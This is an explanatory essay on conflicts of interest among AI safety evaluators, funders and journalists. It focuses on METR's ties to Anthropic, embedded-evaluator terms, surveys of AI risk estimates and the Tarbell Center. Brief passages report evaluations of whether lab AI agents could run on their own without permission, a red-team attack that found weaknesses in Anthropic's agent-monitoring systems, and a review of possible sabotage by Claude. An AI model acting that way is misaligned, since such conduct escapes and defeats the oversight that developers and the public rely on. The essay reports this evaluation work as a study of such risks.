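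METR also employs people who used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ajeya Cotra, who is on its technical staff, used to work on AI grants at Open Philanthropy. Barnes wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise join a lab, and that the labs' soaring pay makes this hard. Many of METR's researchers could therefore earn far more at the companies they assess. A researcher who might want such a job later has some reason not to antagonize the labs now, although people who cared mainly about money would probably have taken the job already. METR can't easily avoid these ties, because few people who have never worked near a lab could interpret a lab's training data.

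The best evidence about access comes from METR itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without permission. METR judged that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't make such an operation hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its confidential information.

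METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this had affected the project. For this reason, it had offered the silent exit and set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still stood by its conclusions. One reader commented below the report, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

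METR's account therefore describes actual influence, not just the risk of it. The omissions are a small worry, because a careful editor would often cut weak and irrelevant claims anyway.

 

A company's ability to leave silently is more serious. If a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding, readers would never have known, and the four that stayed would have looked more typical than they were. METR deserves credit for disclosing all this, but it still depends on the companies.

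METR's list of risk assessments shows the same dependence. Of the 22 assessments, 19 were partnerships with the companies concerned. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR can assess a lab's unreleased models only while the lab gives it access.

### How auditors of company accounts compare

Financial auditors take payment from the companies they audit, a conflict of interest that METR has avoided. To limit this conflict, US rules bar an auditor from owning shares in a client or keeping its books, and require the lead partner on an audit to hand over to someone else after five years. A public regulator inspects the audit firms. A listed company must have an audit, and if it dismisses its auditor, it must promptly tell investors and describe any recent disagreements with the auditor.

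METR is more independent than an auditor when it comes to pay, but it has weaker legal protections in nearly every respect. No statute requires Anthropic to give METR access. A company that fires its auditor has to disclose it, whereas a lab in METR's pilot could have withdrawn without telling the public.

In an earlier statement, METR said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found and without the access that a proper evaluation needs.

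Many of the rules for auditors date from the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. Accenture's position at Anthropic raises a similar concern. Anthropic chose Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, a standard METR would meet but Accenture would not.

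This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's stated standard. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators should be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and receiving no funding from it. Perhaps Anthropic doesn't count a fee for the evaluation itself as funding. Nonprofit evaluators, by contrast, are expected to use their own money.

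### Six researchers inside Anthropic

The terms of METR's access to Anthropic were in dispute until shortly before Anthropic announced them. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about the limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

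Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, roughly what its own risk assessment teams have. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

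METR can publish its assessments without approval, as CNA also reported. Anthropic may require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR may dispute them publicly if it doesn't reveal what was redacted. No other evaluator has such good terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's permission to publish.

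These terms address much of what METR disclosed about its spring pilot, but not who chooses the reviewer. Anthropic picked METR, as OpenAI picks its own assessors, and a lab that disliked a series of reports could pick someone else next time. Doing so would hurt Amodei's reputation, because he has praised METR by name, but it would do less harm to a company that had never made a public promise.

Anthropic compared the arrangement with the bank examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thought the comparison worked against Anthropic. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement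 the best news he had seen all week. Both men's companies could gain if outside testing became more common, but Krell's point about staffing is still sound. Bank examiners also work for the government, and the bank can't ask them to leave.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, signing the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choices but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised. Apollo, for example, can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If METR works inside both companies, it becomes a little less dependent on either, since losing access to one would still leave it with access to the other.

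### The assessment of 5 November

METR's most important report on Anthropic so far appeared two weeks before the company's shares began trading. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The clearest public evidence was Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was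 not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty.

METR also saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

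Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it used that right heavily. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic could not block METR's overall conclusions. Those conclusions did rest on redacted material, and METR was allowed to disclose whether they did.

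METR admitted that this left the public relying on its judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's reading of ambiguous evidence they can't see, and an evaluator's conflicts of interest matter most in that situation.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but it supports the same secrecy as the first, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted text each reason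 covers.

A UK committee has asked for the full text. Mowshowitz, who would have liked fewer redactions, wants Congress to see it too, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion of a subpoena. If a public body read the text confidentially, that would address McCandlish's worry about competitors and give METR's interpretation its first check by someone Anthropic hadn't chosen.

McCandlish also said that this project began well before the embedded-evaluator scheme and was separate from it. The heavy redactions of 5 November therefore don't show that the October terms, which allow only narrow redactions, have failed. The first large report that METR publishes under those terms will be a better test.

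### Does the work favour Anthropic?

The headline finding of the November assessment is poor evidence for or against METR's independence. People who worry about AI were alarmed to read that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, but an investor reading the same sentence two weeks before the listing could take it as praise for the product. METR's estimate was also close to the acceleration of 1.7 times that Anthropic had reported in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, which was well inside METR's interval. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

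A second document that METR published the same day is more useful, because it contains a criticism that could only embarrass Anthropic. In it METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR had seen both the public report and a private version, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. After reading the acceleration assessment, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Her career is also one of the best illustrations of METR's ties to the funders of AI safety.

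METR had criticised Anthropic before the row over its funding began. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the sample size, wording and framing of a staff survey Anthropic had relied on, and said the argument overlooked ways AI could substantially speed up research. In March, a METR researcher had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

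METR found fault with Anthropic's reasoning, its monitoring and its public account of its progress. These findings don't fit the pattern that would serve Anthropic best, in which its models look formidable and its precautions look sound.

METR has sometimes been less critical. In its March review of a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) thought that Anthropic had labelled most of its five redactions appropriately. In October it questioned the methods of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's summary. An honest evaluator would sometimes agree with the company, so neither judgement is suspicious in itself. However, they show that METR criticises Anthropic's arguments more readily than its conclusions, and a cautious evaluator that wanted to be invited back would do the same.

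METR gave little weight to the most frightening evidence, which is not what we would expect if its funders rewarded alarm. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because it came from quick Slack polls and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also noted that its own estimate might be too high, because Anthropic's index favours tasks that are easy to check and its progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

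The main gap in this evidence is that it includes only what METR published. METR says it left some unflattering claims out of the spring report, so its critics can't examine them. A better test would give the same evidence to two teams, only one of which needed future access, and compare what they published. Until someone runs that test, the record is strong evidence against Bass's claim that METR can't risk hurting Anthropic, but only weak evidence against Gyges's claim, because an evaluator can publish serious criticisms and still soften less important ones.

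### What a legal duty of independence would change

The White House accord of September 2026, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies promised to use outside auditors, is voluntary. State law could go further, but California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to report how much third parties took part in their risk assessments without setting a standard for how independent those third parties must be. The effect of the newer auditor rules in Illinois and California depends on which ties between auditors and developers they cover.

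The easiest rule to write would be a ban on owning shares in a lab or doing other business with it, because financial auditing already has one. It could disqualify an evaluator in Accenture's position, but it would hardly affect METR, which already refuses the labs' money. Free tokens would need a separate rule. The simplest would let evaluators accept the tokens an assessment requires and make them pay for any others, or at least put a price on them.

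Addressing Bass's complaint would require a rule about donors, because the shares he objects to belong to people at least one step removed from METR. Lawmakers could require an auditor to name any donor who provides more than, say, a tenth of its budget and owns part of a company it audits. A complete ban on donors with such holdings would be harder to justify, because it could exclude foundations with ordinary investments in Amazon or Google, which both own large stakes in Anthropic.

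Gyges's objection about access calls for a duty on the lab rather than the auditor. If a lab must admit an evaluator and can't dismiss it without a public explanation, the evaluator has much less reason to protect its relationship with the lab. If the law requires an audit but lets the lab choose the auditor each year, METR would still have to worry about being invited back, even if none of its donors owned Anthropic shares.

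## Do careers and fundraising in AI safety reward high estimates of risk?

Money from Anthropic's shares reaches safety groups only through intermediaries. A safety researcher's salary is a more direct financial interest, and would be one even if no donor had ever invested in a lab.

### Andrew Ng on the rewards of alarm

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI investment fund, argued in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch, that there are incentives for "doomsaying". Most of those he lists apply to companies and politicians. Companies can use doomsaying mainly for regulatory capture and marketing, and legislators can use it to present themselves as saviours. People who sell compliance services gain from laws that create compliance work, and Ng thought a prominent backer of California's SB 1047 had this conflict of interest.

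Ng's argument about individuals is harder to dismiss. He has seen people make mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. After a few such steps, they feel obliged to stay consistent with their earlier statements. This can happen without anyone lying or getting rich. But a sceptic who is praised for calling the fears science fiction could become more extreme in the same way, and Ng has a large audience for saying so.

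Ng conceded that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and said that he therefore usually argues about the effects of a policy. He also encouraged people to be open about their own motives. He said he was strongly in favour of the AI community and open source, but didn't mention his fund.

If praise makes people more alarmist, researchers who become famous for their warnings should raise their estimates of risk more than colleagues who were equally worried at first but stayed obscure. The comparison matters because AI has improved so quickly that many people's estimates would have risen anyway.

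### What a change of mind would cost

Critics argue that a safety researcher's whole job depends on the risk being high. A researcher who concluded that it was tiny might lose her post, her standing in the field and some of her friends. Defenders reply that anyone who wanted money or fame would have picked almost any other career. Both can be right, because someone can enter the field for other reasons and still have a lot to lose by leaving it.

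Bias depends more on how much a researcher would lose by moving to another job, which varies a great deal within the field. An engineer at METR would lose little. On its *Careers* page, METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" and matches staff retirement contributions up to 8% of salary. A lab might not raise her base pay by much, but it could give her shares, which METR can't.

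METR's salaries weaken the claim that safety researchers earn much less than their peers at the labs. But they don't do much to support the critics' case, since someone who could easily get a well-paid job at a lab has no financial need to keep believing that AI is dangerous.

Policy analysts and campaign organisers have fewer alternatives than engineers do. Labs want fewer people with their skills, and some labs would hesitate to hire someone who had spent three years demanding that they shut down. Journalists whose AI coverage is paid for by a safety funder may have even fewer alternatives. The Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that places reporters in newsrooms, pays them $75,000 to $120,000 a year, or $115,000 to $135,000 for senior fellows, according to its *Fellowship* page. That is good pay for a young reporter when newsrooms are cutting jobs. The argument that people have a financial incentive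 to give high estimates of risk is therefore weakest for the highly paid engineers whose technical judgements carry the most weight.

Nobody can test whether a piece of research has made catastrophe less likely as easily as engineers can test whether a model has become better at writing code. A safety researcher's reputation therefore depends heavily on what her colleagues think of her work, and most of them believe the danger is serious. If she moved to an AI lab, she would find it easier to match her salary than to keep her reputation.

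A few people have publicly argued against the field's usual view, and their experiences differ. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, wrote widely read counterarguments to the case that AI will destroy humanity. She kept her job, although she had not concluded that the risk was negligible. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil worked at Epoch AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy funded, and were publicly sceptical of some standard arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe. In 2025 they left to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. Some effective altruists accused them of betrayal, while well-known technology investors backed the company.

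The Mechanize founders lost standing in the field but had good prospects outside it. However, their critics were at least as angry about the company as about any estimate of risk. A researcher who changed her mind and quietly took another job would attract no attention, so we can't infer from the public cases what usually happens.

### Does the job change the belief, or the belief lead to the job?

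People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to apply for jobs trying to prevent it. High estimates of risk in surveys of safety researchers may therefore reflect who enters the field rather than how working in it changes their views. People who stop believing in the danger are also more likely to leave, which raises the average estimate among those who stay.

Working in AI safety could raise a person's estimate of risk, or a high estimate could lead her to take the job. In the first case, her estimate should rise after she joins and perhaps fall after she leaves. In the second, it should already have been high when she applied. A survey conducted on one date can't distinguish between these cases.

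Selection does less damage to an individual researcher's credibility, because her salary may have had no effect on what she believes, but it makes agreement within the field weaker evidence. If one in ten machine-learning researchers thought the danger was grave, and only those researchers went into AI safety, a poll of safety researchers would find near-unanimity even though nine in ten machine-learning researchers disagreed. The safety researchers' arguments could still be right, but the number of people making them would be very weak evidence for them.

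### Specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute measured this disagreement in a 2022 tournament. It asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, about threats to humanity. The median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. The two groups exchanged arguments for months without converging.

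Critics of AI safety see the eightfold gap as a sign that the specialists' careers influenced their estimates, since superforecasters' careers don't depend on AI being dangerous. But selection could affect both groups, because a forecaster who came to think the risk was 5% might well have left forecasting to work on AI safety, and would then have counted as a specialist in the tournament.

In a follow-up published in 2024, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss the subject for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters whose careers didn't depend on the answer, and they barely changed their estimates either, so people can evidently hold on to a view about AI risk without a financial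 reason to.

The institute later checked some of the tournament's short-term predictions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given an AI system a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. An AI system did so in July 2025. If the specialists had been exaggerating to help their careers, we would expect them to have predicted too much progress. This is only indirect evidence about their extinction estimates, because a system can be very good at mathematics without being dangerous.

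### What researchers outside the field believe

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) compared safety researchers with other AI experts. He was on an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Among respondents, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. A respondent could consistently hold both views.

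The averages for each group, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), were as follows.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

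The safety researchers' answers to the first statement were far from everyone else's. But only ten safety researchers took the survey, and all their averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered this part. Most came from Field's own fellowship. The industry respondents were slightly less worried than the academics, as one would expect if the charge against builders were true, but there were so few industry respondents that the difference could easily be chance.

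Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. He took this as a reason to explain the concepts better, and it may be one. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, so the correlation doesn't show that reading about these ideas makes people more worried.

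The AI Impacts surveys are much larger, and most of their respondents don't depend on safety grants for their income. In the third survey, released in January 2024, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals responded. Half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5% or more. These estimates are hard to attribute to the self-interest of safety researchers.

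The AI Impacts survey could still reflect the interests of the people who wrote its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections from researchers who noted that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American society for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective. Some questions asked respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

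Grace replied that, short of denouncing effective altruism, she could hardly stop people objecting that her group were effective altruists. In response to the charge of bias, she pointed to an article she had written against the case for extinction and said that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people assumed. She also thought that at least one survey should ask whether AI researchers consider extinction a real possibility.

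Grace's record is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that her funders decide what she thinks, but it doesn't address Dietterich's complaint about the questions, which would apply even if a chipmaker had paid for them. The survey's results suggest that wording mattered. The median answer rose to 10% when the question specified that humans would lose control of advanced AI, although extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Many respondents clearly had no firm number in mind.

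We also don't know how representative the survey's respondents were. About 20,000 researchers received invitations, and roughly 14% took part. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face who ignored her invitation, suspected that those who answered were more junior or keener to have their voices heard. She also objected that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

A different question gave a very different impression. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them *most* about AI and let them answer in their own words. Only about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first, at about 11%, and another 4% mentioned the difficulty of aligning or controlling AI. The team works on responsible innovation. It sorted the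 answers by hand, which Karanam acknowledges involved subjective judgement.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because a researcher could tell AI Impacts that the chance of extinction is 5% and tell the London team that she worries most about fraud. Advocates who quote only the 5% mislead their readers, as do critics who quote only the 3%. The London team also found that similar shares of researchers in universities and in industry worried about existential risk. This is some evidence against a simple theory that employers decide what researchers fear, though most industry researchers don't work at frontier labs.

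### Appeals that go further than the evidence

Advocates sometimes claim more than their evidence can support. In March 2023 Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in The New York Times that more than 700 researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had been surveyed about AI risk, and that half had given at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. Harris and Raskin had co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of technology.

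They were describing an earlier AI Impacts survey. The 700 had written conference papers, many of them worked at universities, and fewer than a quarter had answered the question that produced the 10% figure. Each error made the claim more alarming. The essay sought public support rather than donations, but it shows how a tentative result can come to sound more certain as advocates repeat it.

The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is far more confident than the median answer in any of these surveys. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have adopted this confidence to attract donors. He had been saying much the same for years, including when it made him sound like a crank. A critic could still say that the alarm helped MIRI raise money, since it began its first fundraiser in six years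 a few months after the book appeared. Yudkowsky's confidence may also be excessive, because the case rests mostly on arguments about systems that nobody has built.

Labs also talk about danger when they have something to sell. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would misuse it. It released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have been sensible, but it also brought OpenAI good publicity.

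The same ambiguity arose in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported Jacob Coxon's resignation warning. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw his post as either a communications disaster or calculated "fear marketing" just before the company's share sale. The marketing theory doesn't easily explain why he said Anthropic had no plan. A company might like investors to hear that its technology is powerful, but it has little to gain from telling them that it doesn't know how to control that technology.

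A lab's warning about a new model is easier to check than a campaigner's warning about extinction, because outsiders can see within months of the model's release whether people misuse it. The lab also doesn't depend on danger for its income, since customers pay for what the model can do. A campaign group's donors give because of the danger, and they may never learn whether the group's warning was right.

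How much this should tempt safety groups to exaggerate depends on who their donors are. A few large funders with expert staff and long-held views about AI provide much of the field's money. A group that depends on them gains little from frightening the public and more from sharing its funder's view of which risks matter. This pressure to agree is less visible than a frightening appeal and probably more effective.

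### The Tarbell Center

The Tarbell Center trains reporters, pays them while they work in newsrooms for nine months, and gives grants for AI journalism. It also publishes Transformer, the news site that investigated Public First Action's hidden donors. Its critics see it as a way for safety donors to buy coverage that frightens the public.

Tarbell depends on very few donors. A grants database, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, records $26 million from 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient Giving provided 89% of it and Jaan Tallinn 8%, while the seven smallest donors together gave about $39,000. The database is probably incomplete, so Coefficient's share may be a little lower. *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, by Amuse on X, reports that Tarbell names Longview Philanthropy among its donors of $1 million or more, but Longview isn't among the largest funders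 in the database.

Tarbell is much more exposed to Anthropic's share price than METR is. Under the middle estimate of Moskovitz and Tuna's stake, Anthropic makes up 43% of their foundation money. If the shares lost half their value, a group that relied on that money for 89% of its budget would lose about 19% of its budget. Tarbell refuses donations from frontier labs but, as Amuse on X points out, accepts them from people who own shares in those labs.

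The dispute over Tarbell's influence became public in late 2025. A Tarbell fellow at NBC News had reported on OpenAI's legal demands to nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC. OpenAI objected that the reporter was paid by Tarbell, whose donors included the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

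OpenAI was right that readers should have known. It was also the subject of the story, and Tani reports that it was frustrated with the funding, not the reporting. Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, called it "telling" that the company attacked the journalism without addressing its findings. He said a "strict firewall" separated funding from editorial work, and that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. Coefficient also said it was not involved in coverage decisions. People at several host newsrooms confirmed that their own editors supervised the fellows.

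Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, including some critical of Anthropic, but that editors should think twice before accepting reporters paid for by a group with a point of view. His own outlet, Semafor, had briefly taken on a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. A media ethics expert he asked for an opinion declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

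A firewall prevents a donor from changing a story, but it doesn't affect who gets to write one. *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, by Amuse on X, compares Tarbell to a patron who never tells a painter what to paint but commissions only painters who already paint what he likes. Its author applied for a grant and noted that the form asked what he had written about AI before and what he planned to write next. He expected Tarbell to reject him and said that a rejection would prove his point. A rejection wouldn't prove it, because grantmakers turn down many applicants and any grantmaker would ask a journalist for earlier work.

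Tarbell's recruitment is better evidence for his argument. Its call for fellows to start in 2025 described ideal applicants as concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* instead described them as "thinking deeply about the implications" of the technology. Optimists could meet the new criterion, but the old one is hard to reconcile with Tarbell's assurance that it judges applicants on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". The 2025 fellows may have been more worried about AI than other reporters before they started at their host newsrooms.

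That assurance appears in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, which reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles. It found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics and that many of their angles were popular with effective altruists. Yet most of its examples concern chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and data centres' energy use. Critics of effective altruism usually complain that it distracts people from these problems. The review also didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same newsrooms, who may have covered the same topics.

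In November 2026 the newsletter Amuse on X accused Tarbell of something closer to a campaign. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, had called for Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign over a scandal at the company. The newsletter said that four Tarbell fellows published articles about the scandal in four different outlets the next day. But by its own descriptions, none of the four articles asked Huang to resign, and one simply explained who a person in the story was. Tarbell had 24 fellows at work, and several of them would probably have written that week about a scandal that Congress was investigating, whoever paid them.

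The newsletter makes a stronger point when it reports that Tarbell's published grant criteria list "catalyzing policy change" as a measure of success and favour stories that reach decision-makers. Many investigative nonprofits have similar aims, but those aims make it harder for Tarbell to claim to have no stake in what happens after publication.

Transformer is more open about its outlook. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* says that AI could soon reshape society and might pose risks on the same scale. Its staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover or in funds that specialise in AI, and it discloses its links to funders when it writes about them. It doesn't disclose friendships, whereas Open Philanthropy made its grant officers list close friends with ties to their grants. In a field this small, a friendship may influence a reporter more than a few shares would.

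Tarbell has pledged to spend $10 million on journalism by the end of 2027, through a new fund for newsrooms and other reporting projects (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first grant, of $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the American public broadcaster NPR, and NPR will receive a further $250,000 (Abu-Fadel 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Grants like these could give Tarbell more influence than its fellowships do, because a newsroom that wants another grant has a reason to keep the funder happy, whereas a fellow mainly needs to impress the editor who might hire her.

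Newsrooms also take money from the builders. Tofel (2026) writes in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* that OpenAI has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, almost as much as Tarbell has ever received. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, discloses that he has consulted for two organisations that distributed much of the money. In *Supporting journalism from classrooms to newsrooms*, OpenAI also describes offering AI tools to more than 50 local news organisations. Tarbell pays specifically for coverage of AI, so its money is more obviously connected to what readers see. But a local editor who relies on OpenAI's grants also has a reason to hesitate before running a hostile story about the company, and her readers would find it harder to notice a story she decided not to run.

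## How strongly do money and conviction bend expert judgement?

A local editor who drops a story critical of her funder may sincerely think the story was weak. Researchers outside AI have tried to measure this kind of influence. Psychologists have randomly assigned people to opposite sides of a dispute, and medical researchers have compared work by authors with different funders and beliefs.

### One case file, two readings

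Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of students the same file about a road accident, in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. One student negotiated for the motorcyclist and the other for the driver, and both knew they had read the same material. Students representing the motorcyclist expected a judge to award more than students representing the driver did, even though accurate predictions earned a bonus.

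In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) trace this bias to the selective way people evaluate information. When students learned their side before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Both groups had the same interests when they negotiated, but only the first had read the evidence with a side in mind. Telling students about the bias didn't help, because they took it to be their opponent's problem. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case cut failures from 35% to 4%.

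Babcock and Loewenstein also studied pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where each side tended to choose comparison districts that supported its demands. This is weaker evidence, since a negotiator may choose a favourable comparison as a tactic without believing in it.

Practising professionals show the effect too. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of the Big Four firms. Half were asked to imagine that the company in each case had hired them, and half that they worked for an outsider who might invest in it. Those in the company's role approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those in the investor's. The auditors had reason to be strict, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen after its collapse and the consent form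 they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues paid people to be impartial. They recruited 112 people to play the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent advising one of them. After advising a client, each agent gave the experimenter a private valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million that a panel of professors had settled on. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their figure by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's valuation.

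The way the agents earned their money made no significant difference. Some received a flat fee, some a share of the client's gains, and some hoped for up to $10 of future business. But there were only 56 agents, spread over six groups, and the sums were small. The result is therefore weak evidence that money doesn't bias people as loyalty does, and we can infer very little from it about an engineer with $830,000 of shares in her employer.

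In a third experiment, every agent received a flat fee, and the two sides were still about $5 million apart. Getting to know the client first made no significant difference. More than half of the agents (57%) bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the panel's, but only 25% were right. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this kind of process "moral seduction", because professionals often don't notice how far a conflict has compromised them.

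### Tobacco money

Researchers have to use published work to study the effect of large sums over many years. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The difference remained after Barnes and Bero controlled for the articles' quality, topic, date and peer-review status.

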